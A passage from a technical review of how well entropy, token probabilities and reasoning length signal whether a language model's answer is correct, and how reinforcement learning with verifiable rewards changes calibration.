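| | instruction-tuned | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| | instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| | instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | reasoning | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Pretraining alone did not make falling answer entropy a sign of progress in the Gemma and Llama base models. The Qwen base model already did well, so pretraining data may matter as much as the stage of training.

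To test whether fine-tuning itself causes the change, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues trained the base version of Gemma 2 2B on worked solutions to grade-school problems and measured the correlation on held-out problems every 25 training steps. The correlation began below zero, rose steadily and stayed positive. This is the most direct evidence that training can create a link between entropy and correctness, but it covers one small model and one kind of problem. The correlation also partly reflects accuracy, because a model that usually ends up with the right answer will usually be converging on it when its entropy falls.

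The distilled DeepSeek model's score of −0.77 on competition algebra is harder to interpret. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute such failures to problems that exceed a model's ability, but they capped generation at 600 tokens and counted every unreadable reply as the same "null" answer. Reasoning models often need thousands of tokens for competition problems, so the model's replies may have matched only because they were cut off. It is also the only model the study lists as trained with reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning a smaller model on R1's outputs and did not apply reinforcement learning to it directly. The study therefore shows little about how reinforcement learning affects the link.

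Measuring the entropy of the trace's own tokens takes less compute than sampling continuations. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) treated uncertainty as a curve over the length of the trace. They used three measures: the entropy at each token, p(1 − p) for the probability p of the chosen token, and an estimate of how much that probability would change if the weights were slightly different. They applied each measure to both the next token and the eventual answer. For each curve, they computed the average early, midway and late in the trace, the slope, and how closely the curve followed a straight line. They then trained a simple classifier on these features to predict which traces ended in a correct answer.

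On grade-school math, this classifier had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.81 for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Wrong traces had higher token entropy throughout, and their entropy fell less as the trace went on. One passage in the paper's discussion gives the opposite direction for the slope, but the abstract and the detailed analysis both give the direction reported here. With only the first 300 tokens, the AUROC was still as high as 0.80, though 300 tokens may be most of the solution for models that don't write long traces.

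On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, the method's AUROC was 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B but close to guessing for two smaller models, at 0.55 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.52 for Qwen2.5 0.5B. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a separate classifier on labeled answers for each model and dataset, so an overseer without such labels could not expect the same results.

### Errors that repeat

Answer entropy cannot detect an error that a model makes every time. Farquhar acknowledged this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

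Tan and colleagues measured the size of this blind spot. For each of four models, they built pairs of test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In each pair, the errors in one set were self-consistent and those in the other varied between samples. Across two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent ones.

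The low scores for answer entropy follow almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. Such an error has the lowest possible answer entropy, so it ties with a right answer that never varies and looks more certain than one that does. The AUROC therefore cannot exceed 0.5, apart from small differences between batches of samples. The poor performance of token probabilities is more informative. Their AUROC fell from 0.65–0.86 on varying errors to 0.46–0.63 on self-consistent ones. A model that repeats an error also tends to give its words a high probability, so token probabilities help little in detecting the errors that sampling misses.

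Tan and colleagues did not establish why models repeat errors, and suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from fine-tuning. Reasoning appears to be another cause. As Althoubi found by running Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, two wrong answers to the same problem match more often when the model reasons. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem and n_a of them are the particular answer a, the chance that two of them match is

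C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

With four wrong answers, three of them the same, C is (3 × 2) ÷ (4 × 3), or 0.5.

The modes with and without reasoning use the same weights, so differences in size or training data cannot explain the result. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model gave 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the match rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.77, even though the model had the same four options per question in both modes.

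The higher match rate with reasoning might reflect harder problems, because a model that reasons makes fewer mistakes and those that remain are on harder problems, where wrong answers might match more often anyway. Althoubi checked this by keeping only the problems on which the model gave at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. One of the ten comparisons had too few problems left to use, and the match rate was higher with reasoning in the other nine. Many of the individual differences are too uncertain to be convincing alone, so the evidence is their consistent direction.

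This concentration of errors made agreement a weaker but still useful signal. On the four benchmarks other than the competition set, agreement among the 8-billion-parameter model's answers had an AUROC of 0.87 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. Across all eight models that Althoubi tested, the AUROC of entropy over eight sampled answers averaged between 0.83 and 0.88. The entropy of the answer's tokens did far worse, with average AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.62. For one model, Olmo-3-Think-32B, its AUROC ranged from 0.39 on one set of mathematics problems to 0.80 on another, so an overseer could not know in advance whether high entropy suggested a right or a wrong answer.

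### Commitment before the answer token

Althoubi also found that, in one case, a signal's direction changed while the model's weights stayed the same. He fitted a formula that predicts whether an answer is right from six signals, including agreement, trace length and the log-probability of the answer's tokens. A positive coefficient on log-probability means that the formula predicts a higher chance of being right for more probable answers.

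| Qwen3 model | Weight, reasoning off | Weight, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | +0.129 | −0.176 |
| 32 billion parameters | −0.080 | −0.379 |

Turning reasoning on changed the sign of log-probability's weight in the smaller model. In the larger model, the weight was already slightly negative and became more negative, and Althoubi claims a reversal only for the smaller one. The evidence for that reversal is thin because each weight comes from a single fit without an error range. The weights also measure what log-probability adds to the other five signals in the formula, not how well it would do alone.

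He attributes this to the trace settling the answer before the model writes it. If a trace ends with "so the total is 42", the answer "42" is nearly certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Suppose 60% of a model's traces end in 42 and the other 40% end in 36, and the model repeats the trace's conclusion as its answer with probability 0.99. The entropy at the answer token is only 0.06 nats after either kind of trace, while the entropy of the answer across traces is 0.67 nats. The uncertainty is in which trace the model writes, so only repeated sampling reveals it.

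Commitment of this kind would make the answer token's probability uninformative but would not by itself make a high probability a sign of error. Althoubi suggests that firmer commitment is a worse sign on the problems a model gets wrong. He did not test that idea or the mechanism as a whole.

An experiment on models that answer questions about images offers a more direct test. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to reason first, and a version trained to reason. They scored each signal by how well it would work for rejecting doubtful answers. A score of 1 means that the signal rejects errors in the best possible order, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. These are the results on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures:

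| | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Mean entropy of the answer's tokens | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

With reasoning, the model became more accurate, but the entropy of its answer tokens became useless as a warning. Agreement became a better warning. But on photographs of cats and dogs, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, the score for agreement fell from 0.525 to 0.264 with prompted reasoning. On a set of expert-level questions, the reasoning-trained version lost only a little of its token-entropy signal.

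Welch and colleagues then looked for the cause of the inflated probabilities. Length alone could not explain them, because longer traces went with lower confidence. They took 3,900 questions on which the model's final answer also appeared in its trace, hid every mention of that answer, and recalculated its probability from the edited trace. The score for sequence probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Because the answers did not change, the improvement must come from their probabilities, which supports the idea that the model was partly copying a conclusion it had already written. The evidence is less clear on MathVista, where hiding random tokens also substantially damaged the ranking, perhaps by breaking up the calculations.

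Commitment to an answer may also explain why Grünefeld and colleagues got useful readings from reasoning models when the answer tokens gave such poor ones. Most of their classifier's predictive power came from uncertainty about the next token in the reasoning trace. They measured this from the start of the trace, when the model could still have reached a different answer.

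## What training for correct answers does to token probabilities

Pretraining pushes a model's token probabilities toward the true frequencies. RLVR changes the same probabilities, but because it rewards correct answers, it favors putting all the probability on the best guess.

### Two objectives for the same question

Suppose a model meets many questions that it cannot tell apart. Answer A is right for a share q of them and answer B for the rest. Since the questions look the same to the model, it gives A the same probability p every time. Its average log loss, which is the penalty used in pretraining, is

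−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. If A is right 60% of the time, the loss is 0.67 nats at p = 0.6 and 1.85 nats at p = 0.99.

If the model samples its answer, its expected accuracy is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

The expected reward is linear in p and increases with p whenever q is above one half, so the best choice is p = 1. With q = 0.6, a calibrated model is right 52% of the time, and a model that always answers A is right 60% of the time. The second model gets more reward, although it has no more information about the questions.

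Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) draw the same contrast for whole responses in *Know When You're Wrong*. They group supervised fine-tuning with pretraining because both use log loss.

### What a penalty for change preserves

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, the average of ln(new probability ÷ reference probability) over the new model's own responses, and multiply it by a number β. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus this penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible solution by setting the slope of the objective to zero:

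new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this solution is unique and traces its form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics.

In the two-answer case, A has an expected reward of q and B has one of 1 − q. If the reference model is calibrated, it gives A the probability q. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B and taking logarithms gives

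ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + (2q − 1)/β

At β = 0.1 and q = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.41 + 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92. At q = 0.8, it is 1.39 + 6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.999.

| Share of questions where A is right | New probability, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.992 | 1 − 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
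| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 1 − 2.2 × 10⁻²⁷ |

The new probabilities are no longer calibrated, but they are still in the right order because both terms on the right-hand side grow with q. The AUROC therefore does not change until the values saturate. In the last column, software that stores probabilities as 32-bit numbers rounds all three to exactly 1, and the ranking is lost.

### When the model can learn the answers

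The derivation assumes a calibrated reference model, training that reaches its optimum, and an answer without a reasoning trace. It also assumes that developers use the penalty, which many now omit. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single outcome to the reward objective itself, so the penalty can oppose that pressure but not remove it.

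The most important assumption is that the model cannot distinguish between the questions. If it can learn the answer to each question, the right answer has a reward of 1 and the wrong one a reward of 0. Training then raises the log-odds of the right answer by 1/β. At β = 0.1, this is an increase of 10, which takes a right answer from a probability of 0.2 to 0.9998. This confidence is justified because the model has learned the answer.

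Ma and colleagues argue that very large gaps between logits on the training questions carry over to similar inputs, where the favored answer may be wrong. If so, the increase in confidence on a new question depends on how closely it resembles the training questions. That increase doesn't have to match the chance of being right, so the probabilities may no longer even rank answers by how likely they are to be correct.

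*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) describes one way the boost could spread. A model computes its logits from a vector that summarizes the text so far, and these vectors tend to point in similar directions even for unrelated texts. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, their average cosine similarity was 0.61, where 1 would mean the same direction. An update that makes a token more probable after one text therefore tends to make it more probable after others. The tokens a model samples are mostly those that already have high probability, so rewarding them concentrates probability on them further. Tomihari proves this for only one of the update's two components, and the other can depend more on the text.

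### GRPO and the division by the standard deviation

GRPO, the usual algorithm for RLVR, calculates each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the others in its group. If a share s of the responses are right, each right one has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) and each wrong one has −√(s/(1 − s)). With seven right out of eight, these are +0.38 and −2.65, so the one failure changes the model more than any single success. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

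GRPO also limits how much a token's probability can change in one round. It stops pushing the probability further once it differs from the old one by more than a set fraction, usually 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore rise to about 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so unlikely tokens gain probability slowly even when they lead to right answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation can itself cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of events that depend on chance. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest for an honest prediction.

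Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and the group contains the predictions 0.7 and 0.9. Over many trials, the average reward is −0.61 for the first prediction and −0.76 for the second, so training should favor 0.7. But subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns any two unequal rewards into +1 and −1. The prediction of 0.9 gets +1 whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and −1 otherwise. Its average advantage is therefore +0.4, and training pushes the model toward it. This happens because the division makes its gains and losses the same size, even though 0.9 originally loses far more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right.

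In a simulation with 20 kinds of question, the GRPO model ended up predicting either 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when Bereket and Leskovec removed the division. Its AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.82, because it gave the same prediction to questions with quite different probabilities. They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on the results of gene-editing experiments, and the ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

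The model gives these probabilities as its output, so the result does not carry over directly to the probabilities of answer tokens. In the two-answer case with a reward of 1 or 0, the standard deviation is the same whichever answer is right. Dividing by it therefore changes the speed of training but not its direction, and the push toward p = 1 comes from the reward.

### Mode collapse

Ma and colleagues state a stronger result about training without a penalty. Their proposition is that any optimal model gives a probability of 1 to a single correct response if nothing in the objective favors entropy. They call this mode collapse.

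Expected accuracy is the total probability of all correct responses, so a model that splits its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" is exactly as accurate as one that always writes "Canberra". The proof shows that at least one optimal model puts all its probability on one response, not that all of them do, so the claim as stated is too strong. With a penalty, the two wordings have the same reward, so the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change.

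In practice, training may still end near a single response. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a network that writes token by token can easily learn to repeat one valid response. Learning to reproduce the reference model's full distribution over valid responses, with the invalid ones removed, is much harder. When β is small, training tends to reach the easier solution.

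### Calibration before and after post-training

Researchers noticed the loss of calibration before RLVR existed. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that models' probabilities were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the probability of a single letter is the probability of the whole answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report as evidence that instruction tuning and training on human preferences damage calibration even when accuracy improves. Later models show the same pattern. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that Llama 3.1-8B was well calibrated on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after pretraining, but that all its post-trained versions were overconfident.

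Why pretraining should calibrate whole answers is less obvious, since it scores only the next token. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. For example, a model might give its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer, until the model gives it 60% of the time, would reduce the log loss by about 0.02 nats per question. They prove that a model is calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds such adjustments whenever they are easy to learn. To make one, the model must be able to predict its likely answer before it writes the first word.

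They tested the resulting predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with up to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses per question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of responses giving the most common answer with how often that answer was right. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and small models did as well as large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the model stayed fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning but not after further training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

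Reasoning also made pretrained models miscalibrated in mathematics, so post-training is not the only cause of miscalibration. This fits the explanation, which applies to problems whose answer a model cannot predict before it reasons. But these models were underconfident, because their most common answer to grade-school problems was almost always right even though it made up much less than 100% of the samples.

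Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned models in five pairs on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each answer. For Llama 3.1-8B, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from 0.018 in the pretrained model to 0.262 in the instruction-tuned one. Across the five pairs, the instruction-tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

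That factor overstates the damage, because the number of right answers above 0.95 also grew. An overseer who trusts every answer above 0.95 needs to know what share of them are wrong. By Huang and colleagues' counts, that share was 2.6% to 3.9% for the pretrained models and 10.5% to 25.6% for the instruction-tuned ones.

The instruction-tuned models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate, perhaps partly because they answered in a chat format while the pretrained models' prompts began with worked examples. To test the effect of format, Huang and colleagues gave three of the instruction-tuned models the same plain prompts as their pretrained versions. The three models then made fewer confident errors, but still 4 to 14 times as many as before post-training, so format explains only part of the increase.

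Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51, which is about the same as guessing. That result does not hold for post-trained models in general. The entropy of sampled answers still worked well in the eight such models that Althoubi tested, mostly on mathematics and science. Huang and colleagues tested short factual answers and sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the sampled answers less varied.

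### Separating the effects of different training methods

Released models have been through several stages of training, so comparing two of them cannot show which stage caused a difference. Xie and colleagues instead trained one model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data. For classification questions, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

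| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

Xie and colleagues say in their summary that GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable, but their results show a smaller effect. ECE fell with both methods, which they attribute to higher accuracy, and GRPO left AUROC unchanged. However, the starting model had already been through GRPO at its developer, Alibaba, so a second round may have done little further damage. The clearest finding is that supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning repaired both calibration and ranking.

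Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found much the same with three sizes of Qwen3. On commonsense questions, the ECE of the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.168 before further training, 0.148 after GRPO and 0.060 after supervised fine-tuning. They also sampled 64 responses per question from the models before further training. The token that gave the final choice had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of responses, depending on the model and the dataset. RLVR can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and hardly any of these had a lower probability at that token.

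To find out why, they took questions that the model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning trace with a trace from another question that led to a different choice. The model switched to the new choice in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. As in Welch and colleagues' experiment with hidden answers, the model seems to do little more than extract the trace's conclusion when it produces the answer token. This weakens the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models answered without a trace, so some of their better calibration may come from the missing trace and not from the training method.

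### How confidence and entropy change during RLVR

Measurements taken during a training run come closest to isolating the effect of RLVR. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, with its reasoning mode off, and tested it on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Their measure of overconfidence, the ECE calculated only over bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model became more accurate.

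It is unclear what this confidence measures. Ma and colleagues define it as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, but for a 500-token solution, a product of 0.88 would require an average token probability of about 0.9997. The figures probably refer to a shorter stretch of text or to some kind of average.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared right and wrong responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave its right responses a higher average log-probability per token than its wrong ones. After GRPO, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller. Jin and colleagues interpreted the smaller gap as a loss of discrimination, but the averages alone cannot establish that, whereas an AUROC would have settled the question. A gap can narrow without changing the order, as in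 the two-answer example at β = 0.1, where the gap between the 0.6 and 0.8 questions shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08.

Over the same training run, token entropy fell very low, which researchers call entropy collapse. Jin and colleagues traced it mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Adding a small reward for entropy made the model less overconfident, and penalizing entropy made it more overconfident. They prevented the collapse by raising the upper limit on changes in a token's probability from 20% to 28%, which let unlikely tokens gain more in each round. In another run, they adjusted the entropy reward to hold entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on competition problems still rose, and it ended higher than in the run where entropy collapsed, so RLVR can improve accuracy without reducing entropy.

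Some RLVR models even gain token entropy. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 responses per mathematics problem from several models before and after RLVR. In two of them, token entropy rose while answer entropy fell by about half or more:

| Model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL (1.5 billion parameters) | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
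| DAPO (32 billion parameters) | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

These models' next-token predictions were less certain, but the models reached the same answer more often. ProRL's developers had used several techniques to keep its token entropy up, including a penalty for diverging from the reference model. In three other models, both token entropy and answer entropy fell. Answer entropy fell in all of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, so its decline is the more consistent effect of RLVR. A rise in token entropy does not mean that a model's answers have become less certain.

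Narrowing the spread of a model's answers helps when the answers are right, but training can also concentrate a model on wrong ones. On puzzles about counting legs, ProRL answered 28% of questions correctly with a single attempt, and its starting model answered 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, the starting model found the right answer to 40% of questions and ProRL to only 30%, because RLVR had made the right answers to some questions too rare to appear in that many attempts.

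Entropy also falls when the reward is not based on correctness. Tomihari trained Pythia with GRPO on scores from a model of human preferences, and the entropy of the first token in its responses fell steadily. The responses also became more alike in meaning and style. The first token of an open-ended reply mostly determines its opening words, so this drop may reflect a narrower range of openings more than greater certainty about facts.

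### Whether the ranking survives

The two-answer derivation predicts that the ranking will last longer than calibration. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, provide a test of this on real models, though they did not measure the probability of the answer itself. They used different methods to train versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same problems and measured how peaked the probabilities were at different points in the response.

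At the first token, before any reasoning, a more peaked distribution was a weak sign that the original model would solve the problem, with an average AUROC of 0.594. After GRPO, the average was 0.320, and the AUROC was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, so a more peaked distribution had become a sign that the model would fail. An overseer who kept using the old rule would do worse than chance, but one who knew about the change could reverse the rule and get an average AUROC of 0.68, higher than before training.

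Confidence averaged over the whole trace became more useful after GRPO. Li and colleagues took a majority vote among the most confident 10% of traces for each problem. For the GRPO model, this raised accuracy to 62.8%, from 57.4% with a vote among all traces. For the original model, it made almost no difference (46.2% and 46.4%). More than half of the improvement came from a single set of 30 competition problems, and Althoubi found no reliable gain from confidence-weighted voting in any of eight models. Still, Li and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the idea that RLVR simply erases the signal. In this case, the useful information moved to a later part of the response.

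### Whether rescaling restores calibration

If training inflates the probabilities but keeps them in order, an overseer can correct them with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number fitted to answers already known to be right or wrong. In the two-answer example at β = 0.1, a temperature of 5.6 lowers 0.92, 0.992 and 0.999 to 0.61, 0.70 and 0.79, close to the true shares of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

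The repair fails if the model has also learned some of the answers, because any single temperature that corrects unjustified confidence also reduces justified confidence. For example, if training taught the model a right answer and raised its probability from 0.2 to 0.9998, the high probability is justified, but the same temperature would cut it to 0.82.

Rescaling often helps, as it did for GPT-4o in Kumaran and colleagues' study. *BALAR* (2026) describes a system that maintains probabilities for possible answers during a dialogue, and temperature scaling improved its calibration for every model and dataset tested. But the best temperature was above 1 on one dataset and below 1 on the other, so a correction fitted to one task could worsen calibration on another. Neither study compared a model before and after RLVR, so they don't show how much of that stage's damage rescaling can undo.

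In an extreme example, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied the method to the stated confidence of a model trained with RLVR. On a set of medical questions, the best temperature was about 47.9. This turns a stated 90% into 51% and compresses all the model's stated confidences into a range from about 50% to 62%, but does not improve their ranking.

Unlike rescaling, more training can improve the ranking as well as the calibration, as supervised fine-tuning did in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. They showed the practical difference with a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25% to only 31%, because nearly all the confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the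 share rose from 2% to 84%, so the operator could use the threshold to choose how cautious the system should be.

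## Reasoning length and response time as signals

Many providers don't release token probabilities, so their users cannot calculate entropy. Trace length and response time are easier to measure. Users can count the tokens in a reasoning trace if they can see it or are billed for it by the token, and they can time the reply. A long trace or a slow reply resembles a person's hesitation, but either can also have causes unrelated to doubt.

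### Why an unsure model might write more

RLVR rewards a trace for ending in the right answer. The first attempt is usually correct on an easy question, but a second approach or a check raises the chance of a reward on a hard one, so training may teach the model to continue until its reasoning looks settled. Suppose each attempt takes 500 tokens and the model stops after each one with a fixed probability. The trace averages 500 ÷ 0.8 = 625 tokens if that probability is 0.8, and 2,000 if it is 0.25. Length therefore tracks doubt if doubt makes the model less likely to stop.

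A reasoning trace can be long for reasons other than uncertainty. Multiplying two long numbers step by step takes many tokens even if the model makes no mistakes, and some models recheck every answer. A short trace can also mislead, since a model that is confidently wrong may stop as early as one that is right.

Researchers who use length as a confidence signal assign higher confidence to shorter traces, so an AUROC above 0.5 means that right answers tend to have shorter traces than wrong ones.

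### Length compared with stated confidence

Devic and colleagues compared length with verbalized confidence in four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Three of them learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek's R1. The fourth, Skywork-OR1, is one of those three (R1-Distill) after further reinforcement learning. The ten datasets included medical exams, school science, trivia, graduate-level questions and a task based on US census data, in which the model guesses whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. The models answered 1,000 questions from each. These are the average AUROCs over the ten datasets and the three ways of asking for confidence:

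| Model | Stated confidence | Trace length | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |

In the reasoning models, length scores within 0.03 of stated confidence on average, but in the model without reasoning training it scores well below. The gaps are larger for some individual prompts. When a 7-billion-parameter model stated its confidence in phrases such as "highly likely", length scored 0.08 higher than stated confidence.

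Devic and colleagues combined the two signals by rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then subtracting length from stated confidence. For example, if a model states 90% confidence, one standard deviation above its average, after a trace two standard deviations longer than usual, the combined score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the long trace outweighs the high stated confidence. The combined score did better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. It needs no labeled answers, and its success means that length carries some information that stated confidence lacks.

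Reasoning length is a useful uncertainty signal even when the prompt does not ask about confidence. For OpenThinker2, its AUROC was 0.735 when the prompt asked only for an answer and 0.738 when the prompt also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The signal therefore does not depend on the model discussing its own confidence in the trace.

Traces cut off by the token limit can explain only a small part of these scores. The models could write at most 4,096 tokens, and a trace that hits the limit before reaching an answer is both long and wrong, which could have inflated the scores. When Devic and colleagues ran two of the models with a limit of 8,192 tokens and random sampling, length's AUROC fell from 0.735 to 0.728 for OpenThinker2 and from 0.720 to 0.693 for Skywork-OR1.

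Reasoning length is a weaker warning of errors on datasets where models make more of them, which is where a warning matters most. Across datasets, its AUROC rose with the model's accuracy, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74 in three of the models. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions that the models got wrong more than half the time, the AUROC was only about 0.55 to 0.64.

Problem difficulty explains some of the link between reasoning length and correctness. Devic and colleagues gave OpenThinker2 10,000 mathematics problems that another language model had already rated for difficulty. Reasoning that led to right answers was longer on harder problems. But among problems with the same rating, length still differed between right and wrong answers, so it provides information that the rating does not. Part of that information may be that some problems are harder for a particular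 model than their ratings suggest.

### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues looked for the cause of the signal in forking tokens, which a model tends to choose at points of high entropy, where the text could easily have gone another way. Typical examples are "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "another". For each model and dataset, they calculated the average entropy where each token appeared and took the 50 tokens with the highest averages, leaving out any that appeared in fewer than 20 responses.

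Counting these 50 tokens in OpenThinker2's traces gave an average AUROC of 0.738, slightly better than length in the same run (0.728) and slightly worse than sequence probability (0.744). Counting only the best single word for each dataset gave an average of 0.724, and that word was "maybe" in seven of the ten datasets. The single-word figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best word after seeing which answers were right. In the model without reasoning training, the 50-token count reached only 0.586.

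Devic and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning raises the entropy of forking tokens because exploring alternatives helps a model find right answers. On this account, an unsure model produces more forks, which make its trace longer. As evidence, they report a median rank correlation above 0.8 between the number of forking tokens and trace length in two reasoning models. But longer texts contain more of almost every common word, so the length of a trace could instead explain its number of forking tokens.

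This worry applies to one of their own tests, which counted a short list of hedges, such as "maybe" and "possibly", and found that the count did about as well as length. The list also includes "or", and the search pattern they printed matches any word that ends in those letters, such as "for". Counts of "for" and "or" track the length of a text much more closely than they track doubt.

### GRPO's length bias

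The link between length and error might also come from the training algorithm. GRPO divides each response's advantage by the number of tokens in the response. A right answer with an advantage of +1 contributes 0.002 per token if it is 500 tokens long and 0.001 if it is 1,000, so training reinforces short right answers more strongly. The per-token penalty for a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 shrinks with length in the same way, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Over many rounds, right answers should become shorter and wrong ones longer, even if the model's doubts have no effect on length.

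Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, removes the division by response length. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each algorithm on competition mathematics problems for about 200 steps, rewarding only correct answers. They tested the trained models on the same ten datasets.

| Signal (average AUROC) | Before training | After GRPO | After Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.558 | 0.585 | 0.591 |
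| Stated confidence | 0.618 | 0.559 | 0.569 |

Length improved as a signal by about as much without the bias as with it, so the bias cannot be the main cause. But the improvement was small, and nearly half of the Dr. GRPO gain came from one set of trivia questions. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, this model's length was still a worse signal than that of the larger reasoning models, which were all trained on R1's traces. Training on those traces may have given them R1's tendency to write more when it goes wrong.

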